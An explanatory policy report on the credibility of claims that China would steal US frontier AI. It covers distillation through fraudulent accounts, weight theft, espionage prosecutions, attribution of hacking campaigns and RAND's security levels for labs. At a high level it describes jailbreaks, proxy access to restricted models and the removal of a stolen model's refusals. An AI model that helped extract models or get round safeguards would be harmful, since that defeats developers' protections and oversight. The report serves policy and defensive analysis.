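# How credible is the threat that China would steal US frontier AI and use it against the United States?

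## What exactly could be stolen, and what does the claim assert?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them, and US officials accuse Chinese organisations of taking the technology. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, which are listed in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called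 the charge groundless and accused Washington of suppressing competition, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Strong evidence of the threat would support export controls, which require a licence before anyone passes a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. If the evidence is weak, the same controls would look more like protectionism, the shielding of domestic firms from foreign competition, whatever reason a government gives.

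The memo and the advisory both concern copying a model by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. The claim that China would steal US frontier AI and use it against the United States is much broader, because it also covers theft by break-in and what China would do with the AI afterwards.

### A model is a file

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a model in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths. When the network gets an example wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts those strengths, and after billions or trillions of examples the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else. Pre-training takes weeks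 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones, which takes less compute (the chips and running time needed to train or run a model) but a lot of human labour. By early 2026, a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights. They are the strengths of the model's connections, and they hold what it learned. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips, which calculate an answer to each question. This process, called inference, needs none of the training data and far less hardware than training did. A trillion weights at one byte each would fill one terabyte, about the capacity of a portable disk. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

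Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell access through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. They also add safeguards, meaning training, filters and account checks that stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. The filters and account checks run on the company's servers and are not part of the file that holds the weights.

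### Four kinds of taking

RAND, a research organisation that grades labs' defences against weight theft on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5, calls the weights the "crown jewels" because whoever copies them has the model itself. The thief can run as many copies as the available chips allow, train the model further and remove its refusals, and the company that built it cannot monitor or stop this. Bengio and colleagues make the same points about open-weight models, which nobody can recall and whose safeguards are easier to remove. To the thief, a stolen model is an open-weight model that few others have. But the weights do not include the training methods, and the copy starts to become outdated at once because the victim goes on to train a successor.

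A thief could also steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, code and know-how for building better models. These secrets have probably become more valuable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements no longer come from size alone and increasingly come from post-training techniques and extra compute at the time of use. Algorithmic secrets don't give the thief a working model, but with enough chips and engineers, they make it cheaper or faster to build one and then its successor. They can be taken in a document or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. A loss through an engineer's memory is hard to detect and even harder to prove.

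Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model on the pairs. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, are especially useful for training because they contain the method as well as the result. The distiller does not get the teacher's weights, needs a student model of its own, and gets an improvement of uncertain size. Since it requires a teacher that is already better, distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, though Bengio and colleagues warn that it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities. Kratsios acknowledged some of these limits, writing that the copyists cannot replicate the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage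 to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Customers in China whom an American provider turns away can also use its model without permission, through a proxy network, a shared premium subscription or a reseller. The September advisory describes all three routes, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. These users can have the model write software, look for security flaws or digest documents, but they get only its answers, and they lose access if the provider closes the account. The safeguards stay on unless a user finds a prompt that gets around them (a "jailbreak"). This kind of use is easy to confuse with distillation because the same account can serve both purposes. The difference is that distillation uses the answers to train another model.

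### Is distillation theft?

Copying weights or secret code out of a company's network is theft in the ordinary sense. Distillation is harder to classify. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers each available property right and finds that none fits well. Copyright could protect a lab's software code, but a distiller does not copy the code, and the model's answers lack the human author that copyright requires. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also thinks copyright infringement is unlikely under existing law. The labs have not alleged patent infringement. A trade secret must be something its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but a lab gives its ordinary outputs to anyone with an account.

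Some argue that collecting a model's outputs in bulk could be trade-secret theft even though any customer can see individual outputs. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and no ordinary customer learns that much about a model. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* discusses a theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together, which the owner chose to release only through controlled access. *Compulife v. Newman* is a loose precedent, in which a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that anyone could look up individually. Sokhansanj counters that the case depended on a proprietary database and on allegations of copied code.

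The argument could depend on whether distillers obtained complete hidden reasoning traces. Sokhansanj grants that this would change the case, but sees no evidence that it happened. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* lists "chain-of-thought processes", another name for such traces, among what the Chinese labs extracted. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that courts have not explicitly decided the legal point.

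Prosecutors have a better case against the use of false accounts. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking a website's terms of service does not usually violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, but using a false identity to regain access after the provider has cut it off might. Sokhansanj, who wants restraint, and the *Just Security* article, which calls for sanctions, nearly agree on this.

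Beijing correctly says that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, sometimes on Chinese models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital to open models. American labs also trained on text scraped from other people's websites and are in court over it, which makes it awkward for them to complain. But the ministry's statement, as Xinhua carries it, does not address the fraudulent accounts. "Illicit distillation" here means distillation done covertly and against the provider's terms, whether or not it is illegal.

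### The four links in the claim

The full claim holds only if four things are all true. Chinese actors must want the technology enough to pursue it (intent). They must be able to get it (opportunity). It must give them something they could not have built, bought or downloaded otherwise (counterfactual gain). And someone must use that gain against US security (hostile use).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst puts the chance that the Chinese state would try to steal a particular model's weights at 95%, the chance of success if it tries at 50%, the chance that a successful theft adds something important at 40%, and the chance that China then uses the addition against the United States at 50%. Multiplying these gives a total probability of 9.5%. If a new intelligence report established that China would certainly try, the total would rise only to 10%, whereas a study that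 raised the chance of an important gain from 40% to 80% would double the total from 9.5% to 19%.

Multiplying the probabilities of each link can also make the danger look too small. Each probability has to assume that the earlier links hold, or the analyst counts the same doubt twice. A state that fails at one lab can also try another, and even a one-in-ten chance of grave harm is serious. Each kind of taking needs its own chain. For illicit distillation, the opportunity is close to certain if the companies' reports are right, and the dispute is over how much the distiller gains.

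Public arguments often treat evidence for one link as evidence for another. The security firm CrowdStrike found that technology was the most targeted industry in the year to March 2026, and that Chinese hacking campaigns matched Beijing's interest in technology and intellectual property, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The Chinese embassy dismissed the findings. If accurate, they are good evidence of intent, but CrowdStrike named no targeted companies, and interest in the sector does not show that anyone has copied a model's weights. Lin (2026), in testimony to a commission that advises Congress, quotes a former FBI director's remark that China's hacking programme is bigger than those of all other major nations combined. The remark is evidence of China's resources, but whether those are enough to steal from a given lab also depends on the lab's defences.

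*Just Security* cites dozens of procurement contracts in which the Chinese military bought systems built on models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. These contracts show that the military wants good AI and would use it, which is relevant to the last link. But they also show that it already has models to work with, which, if anything, reduces what it would gain from a theft.

Reports sometimes also confuse different kinds of taking. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI* quotes Kratsios describing jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The Washington Examiner used "espionage" in its headline and described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks, which would lead a reader to think that hackers had broken in and stolen the models.

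### The Chinese actors

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) runs China's civilian foreign intelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes it as the country's premier spy agency and links it to increasingly sophisticated intrusions, some through victims' suppliers. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own intelligence services under the Central Military Commission and treats cyber operations as part of warfare. Its Strategic Support Force led those operations until 2024, when the PLA dissolved it and gave the task to a new Cyberspace Force. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also hacks.

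A break-in by a private company's employees may still be a state operation, because contractors do much of the state's hacking. *Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* (Brazil 2024) concludes from the leaked files of one contractor, i-Soon, that the state needs private firms to meet its growing demand for intelligence. *A three-beat waltz*, a report from the security firm Sekoia, says the hacking groups that Western analysts track under code names are probably mixtures of state and private staff. Citizen Lab (2026), a research group in Toronto, sees a shift towards state-sponsored attacks by private contractors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners have linked three Chinese companies to one global campaign (*UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign*).

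The September advisory accuses private Chinese AI labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of illicit distillation. It says the Chinese government is "likely" aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it. A lab that copies a rival's model to sell a better product has a commercial motive. For the Chinese state to use that lab's model against the United States, someone would have to give the state the model, or the state would have to get it as any other customer would.

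### What the National Intelligence Law requires

American officials often treat that last step as automatic because of Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). It obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn of it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand such help. Their officers may also question people and examine files under Article 16, and requisition communications equipment and buildings under Article 17. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the act is a crime.

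The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) interprets China's National Intelligence Law as requiring private organisations to assist the security ministries. Tanner (2017) gives a fuller argument in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Earlier security laws mostly directed citizens to help guard against spies, while this one creates a duty to help the state gather intelligence. The law does not define "intelligence", state a right to refuse, or distinguish obstruction from simply failing to help.

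The Beijing law scholar Gu Bin, however, argues that foreigners often misunderstand Article 7 and that their fears are overblown. *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (The Diplomat, 2019) quotes this view in order to attack it. The law's text gives Gu some support. Article 11 tells agencies to collect information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China, which sounds like counter-espionage rather than an order to steal from American laboratories. Article 8 requires respect for the rights of individuals and organisations, and the penalty is for obstruction. But Article 10 authorises intelligence work abroad as well as at home, by whatever means are "necessary", and Article 2 counts economic development among the interests that intelligence serves.

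Even the law's drafting history can be read two ways. An earlier draft listed "enterprises" among those who must help, but the final version refers only to organisations. Tanner sees the change as a concession, while Carlsson (2025), in the Swedish policy brief *Kinas underrättelselag*, sees a deliberate choice of a word broad enough to cover everyone, including foreign companies' Chinese branches.

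Carlsson's more important point is that the law's wording matters less than either camp supposes, because the law confirmed an existing practice. Courts answer to the party-state, as they did before 2017, so a company has little means of resisting a demand from the security services. If that is right, a narrow reading of Article 7 should not reassure an American lab, since the state could get a Chinese company's models anyway. Even a broad reading does not prove that the state has ordered any company to steal. US officials, quoted by Just Security, allege that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, so their accusation does not depend on compulsion.

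## What does the record of Chinese espionage show?

Chinese state hackers have broken into American government departments, telephone companies and defence contractors many times. Engineers have taken AI secrets from American companies and tried to use them to build businesses in China. But no company or government has publicly confirmed that China, or anyone else, has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

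The strength of each hacking case as evidence depends on attribution, which means identifying who was behind the intrusion. Investigators compare the attackers' tools, rented servers and choice of victims with those of earlier attacks. Intelligence agencies also use intercepted messages and informants' reports, which they rarely publish, so outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Beijing denies almost all such accusations. An attribution deserves more trust when it names a company or a person, because journalists and researchers can then look for contracts and company registrations that support or contradict it.

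### What the hackers took

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to Beijing. The group copied about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated for the US government, explained in 2024 how the hackers got in. To open a mailbox, a user's software presents a token, a digital pass signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys. The hackers had a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made Microsoft's systems accept it for government and business mailboxes too.

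The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because the department had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The board reported that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got the key. Microsoft at first had only moderate confidence that the hackers were based in China. The board linked them to the Chinese state, partly because Google's researchers had connected them to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign that stole intellectual property from Google and attacked many other companies. The attribution is fairly strong, though the public has seen little of the technical evidence.

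The hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies, including AT&T and Verizon. It took records of who had called whom, some private communications of people in politics and government, and information about court-ordered wiretaps. The campaign targeted more than 200 US companies and extended to 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). In August 2025, CISA and its American and foreign partners blamed hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. Their advisory linked the activity to several Chinese companies, including Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, according to Northeast Herald's *NSA, others guide to counter China's state-sponsored actors*. This is one of the best-supported attributions on record, although the governments that signed the advisory share intelligence, so their conclusions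 are not fully independent.

Volt Typhoon stole much less. US agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies and stayed in some of them for at least five years. It mostly used administrative tools already installed on its victims' computers, which made its activity hard to distinguish from the staff's. Because the networks held little worth spying on, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. A Chinese government agency called Volt Typhoon a criminal ransomware gang and accused Washington of inventing the rest. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the attacks at a private meeting with US officials in Geneva. The case is strong evidence of hostile intent, but little evidence either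 way on whether China wants American AI.

The most detailed recent account of a hacking contractor is FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published on 26 August. (CNMF is the Cyber National Mission Force, a US military unit.) It identifies QTFY as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018 that employs former soldiers and does business with units of the MSS, China's civilian spy agency. The group built QScan, a system that searches the internet for vulnerable machines and attacks them using a library of more than 200 exploits, programs that each take advantage of a known flaw. QScan processed over two million tasks on one day in 2024. A second product, QTRouter, hides the attackers by passing their traffic through rented servers and hijacked household devices.

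In May 2024, hackers using QTFY's tools took data from more than 300 organisations worldwide, including US defence contractors, banks and universities. Four months later, hackers using the tools attacked three Department of Energy laboratories through "zero-day" flaws, for which no fix yet existed. Unusually, the advisory gives some of the evidence linking the group to the state. Identifying marks in QTRouter's traffic indicated that Chinese government personnel in four places were using it themselves. The advisory does not say that the MSS ordered each attack, and the group also bought and sold access to victims' networks on a freelance market.

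Eight of the 23 dated entries in the advisory's sample of QTFY's activity describe failed attempts to get in, including one against a semiconductor company in February 2024. No entry names an AI developer. Much of the activity consisted of trying known flaws on enormous numbers of machines, which works against organisations that are slow to install updates. Stealing from a well-guarded lab would take patient work on one target, as Storm-0558 showed at Microsoft. The US authorities said on the day the advisory came out that they had disrupted both platforms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Group QTFY Uses Custom-Built Platforms to Target US Infrastructure*.

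### Are the hackers after AI?

Hackers linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms in the year to March 2026, according to CrowdStrike (2026). One group tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 mostly American organisations, and another repeatedly broke into North American technology firms and kept its access.

CrowdStrike announced these findings under a headline saying that China "steals AI capabilities it can't build", but its own summary is more careful. There, the company infers from China's wish for technological self-sufficiency that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target", and its examples include mail servers that might give access to government communications. The hackers also want to reach technology firms' customers, so they have a reason to attack a software supplier even if it has no valuable AI.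 The 58% figure does not measure attacks on AI labs, because the sector covers computer hardware, IT services, semiconductors and software, as TechInformed's *CrowdStrike China-linked groups drove 58% of state tech intrusions* explains. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it gains customers when companies fear them.

North Korea targets the sector too. One of its groups accounted for 47% of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions there, in which a person types commands instead of leaving the work to automated malware. (The 58% comes from a different count, so the two figures don't conflict.) The group's members take remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the regime. They have already found a way to get hired, which any spy service interested in AI would also need to do.

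### The engineer who copied Google's plans

The fullest public account of AI secrets leaving an American company for China comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding. Google hired him in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The government said he transferred 1,255 documents in all, about 14,000 pages, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports. He copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them.

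The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This material was closest to algorithmic secrets, and none of the charges concerned model weights.

Meanwhile, around June 2022, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names as Rongshu. The start-up offered him $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares, according to Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies*. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told investors that he would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He also applied for a Shanghai government "talent plan", a scheme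 for attracting skilled people to China, and wrote that he wanted to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) recounts that Google learned what Ding was doing in late 2023, after he had given a public presentation to potential investors in China. That was about a year and a half after his first upload. Prosecutors said a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. In December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

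Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, and the Justice Department accused him of secretly working "to enrich himself" and two Chinese companies. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which carries a longer maximum sentence. At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that Ding had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and that documents open to thousands of employees could not be trade secrets. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

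On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out seven of those convictions, all for economic espionage, and let the theft convictions stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. But the prosecution had based its theft charges on the uploads, which ended in April 2023, while its evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October. Prosecutors replied that he had planned the partnership from the start, and that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that the theft was already complete in April. He called it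 "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing the theft convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

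On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three related firms. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, as the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

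The case proves that secrets were stolen from one of the world's leading AI companies, but not that the Chinese state asked for them or received them. The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed them to anybody. Still, the acquittal depended on timing, and the trial evidence indicated that by late 2023 Ding hoped to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips. Beijing's policies may have encouraged him without anyone ordering the theft. The case is awkward for Google whatever the courts finally decide, because an employee who wasn't especially cunning copied its plans for most of a year.

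### Spies and job-changers

The Chinese state's role was much clearer in other US cases. In 2022 a judge sentenced Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. Xu and his associates had invited one of the company's engineers to lecture at a Chinese university, then asked him for technical documents. The FBI took over the engineer's side of the correspondence and lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. In Xu's case, prosecutors had an intelligence officer, his messages and a list of what he wanted, but they had nothing comparable against Ding.

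Prosecutors can win an economic espionage case without catching a spy. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, for conspiring to commit economic espionage involving turbines. Zheng had argued, as Ding later did, that the evidence was insufficient.

The public cases involving AI secrets are mostly about people changing jobs. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 to taking files from Apple's self-driving car project as he prepared to join a Chinese carmaker. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking secrets about its Grok models on the way to a job at OpenAI. OpenAI is an American company, and people who steal to advance their careers will take secrets to whoever is hiring. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files about missile-detection technology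 from a company near Los Angeles, was sentenced to 46 months, according to the Justice Department, far longer than Ding's sentence. Like Zhang, he pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft, not espionage.

Prosecutors have also wrongly suspected people of spying. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme to prosecute Chinese espionage, in 2022 after several cases against scientists collapsed.

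Three cases from the autumn of 2026 show how varied the threat to Silicon Valley is. In October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, on a charge of hiding a recorder behind a television in a room where executives discussed sensitive research. Staff found the device about two days after he allegedly planted it, according to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. His trial is set for 20 January, according to Constantin (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. The authorities have not publicly linked him to China.

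In November prosecutors accused a Russian, Igor D'iu, of photographing the laptop screens of a defence company's staff in a coffee shop near their office in Palo Alto. Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026) also reports that Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, on 12 November after admitting an affair with a Chinese executive. US intelligence officials believe the executive is a spy. If they are right, a Chinese service got close to one of the most important people in the industry, but their belief is not evidence that the executive obtained any secrets.

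### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025. No company or government has publicly confirmed one in the year since.

Weights have leaked, though. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither was among the most capable models of its day, and Mistral described its model as an old one. Both companies had already given the files to outsiders, and the leaks became known because the leakers published the files, which a spy service would not do.

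The best-known break-in at a frontier lab happened in early 2023, when a hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work. According to the *New York Times*, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He was warning about what a state might do next, and nobody has shown that China was behind the breach. The breach stayed out of the public record for more than a year, until the *Times* revealed it in July 2024.

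In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to a small group of approved organisations. That month, unauthorised users gained access to the model through the systems of one of Anthropic's outside vendors. They could send it questions and read its answers, but no public evidence indicates that they copied its weights or worked for China.

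A more serious suspicion followed in June. The White House placed Mythos under export control partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed the model, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor. Albergotti relied on one unnamed source and could not establish which organisation was suspected, how it gained access, or how the White House found out. The White House did not immediately respond to his questions. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the order with the company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly attributed the order to a jailbreak of Fable 5, the consumer version of Mythos.

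Others added to the story as they repeated it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites Semafor for the claim that the group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. Semafor's article, as updated on 13 June, says only that the group was suspected of having access to Mythos. These are separate accusations, because anyone with an account could try to jailbreak Fable 5, but only organisations approved by Anthropic could use Mythos.

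FutureSearch's *China linked entity obtained Mythos access* identifies the suspected organisation as SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that received Mythos from Anthropic in early June for defensive security work. FutureSearch judges the company's link to China weak, since the case for one relies mainly on old or minor business ties, such as a past joint venture. If the identification is right, Anthropic itself granted the reported access to a company from an allied country. The identification is uncertain, so the Semafor report is best treated as an unconfirmed lead.

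Even if the suspicion were correct, the group would have had access to a running model, not a copy of its weights. It would have lost that access in June, when Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

### How much does the silence prove?

The lack of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring, because the cases above show that victims often fail to notice or speak up. A customer discovered the Microsoft intrusion. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years, and Google found out about Ding after he had advertised himself to investors. OpenAI kept its breach quiet until a newspaper learned of it.

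US law does little to make AI labs disclose thefts. The US stock market regulator requires listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private while they built their best-known models. California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, made developers report stolen weights to the state only if the theft led to death or injury. A lab that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep it secret, and a government investigating the theft might ask it to do so to avoid alerting the thief.

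The lack of public reports of a theft is still some evidence that none has happened, and its strength depends mostly on how likely the public would be to learn of one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that someone has stolen the weights of a frontier model, and thinks the public would have learned of such a theft 30% of the time. Having heard nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 15%. If the public would have learned of it 80% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

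Several facts suggest that chance is not tiny. Frontier labs employ many people who talk to journalists, and some have resigned in public over safety. American officials spent much of 2026 accusing China of copying models. Proof that China had stolen weights would have strengthened their case far more than evidence of fraudulent accounts, yet neither the White House memo in April nor the joint advisory in September was about such a theft. Officials may be protecting their sources, but they have published sensitive findings about Salt Typhoon and QTFY.

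The QTFY advisory appeared more than two years after the group's tools had taken data from over 300 organisations, and a careful theft of model weights could take at least as long to surface. The absence of reported thefts is therefore stronger evidence about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, than about models released in the autumn of 2026.

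## Could Chinese state hackers take model weights today?

The Chinese state could probably steal a frontier model's weights if it made the theft a priority and kept trying. Anthropic admits that it has not designed its defences to stop the best state hackers, and no rival has shown that it can stop them. It is harder to judge whether China would try, because copying terabytes unnoticed is difficult and a failed attempt would have consequences for China.

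### RAND's five security levels

The labs' critics use a scale from RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach a model's weights, in nine categories. These range from tricking an employee into revealing a password to a military takeover. Each vector had either a documented real-world use or the support of several experts.

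The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each vector. According to RAND, an amateur had less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states had more than an 80% chance. Each security level is a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

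| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
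| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The percentages are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. RAND offered the security levels as guidelines rather than a certification standard, so two competent assessors could rate the same lab differently.

Chinese state hackers fall into more than one row of the table. QTFY, the contractor that scanned the internet for machines with known flaws, mostly used methods that an SL3 lab should withstand. The hackers who forged Microsoft's login tokens were more skilled, and a lab would want at least SL4 to defend against them. SL5 is meant for the rare operation that a state staffs with its best people for years.

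### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited security assessments and two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that a lab at SL3 can withstand conventional attacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

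Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and far short of what would keep China out (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). In the same article, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do a lot more and should be required to.

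Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter for industry and government together. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company gave a security level in the replies ProtoThema reported. The weight the rating deserves depends on how much of each company's systems the assessors could inspect, which the public does not know.

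Anthropic's own admissions are better evidence than an anonymous rating. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company's report says these protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown flaws into a new attack. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers, but it cannot inspect its rivals' defences and has an interest in making its own weakness look normal. Its admission about its own systems is more credible, because a company that sells to banks and governments gains little from admitting that state hackers could get in.

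ASL-3 covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, according to the policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Much of QTFY's work fits that description.

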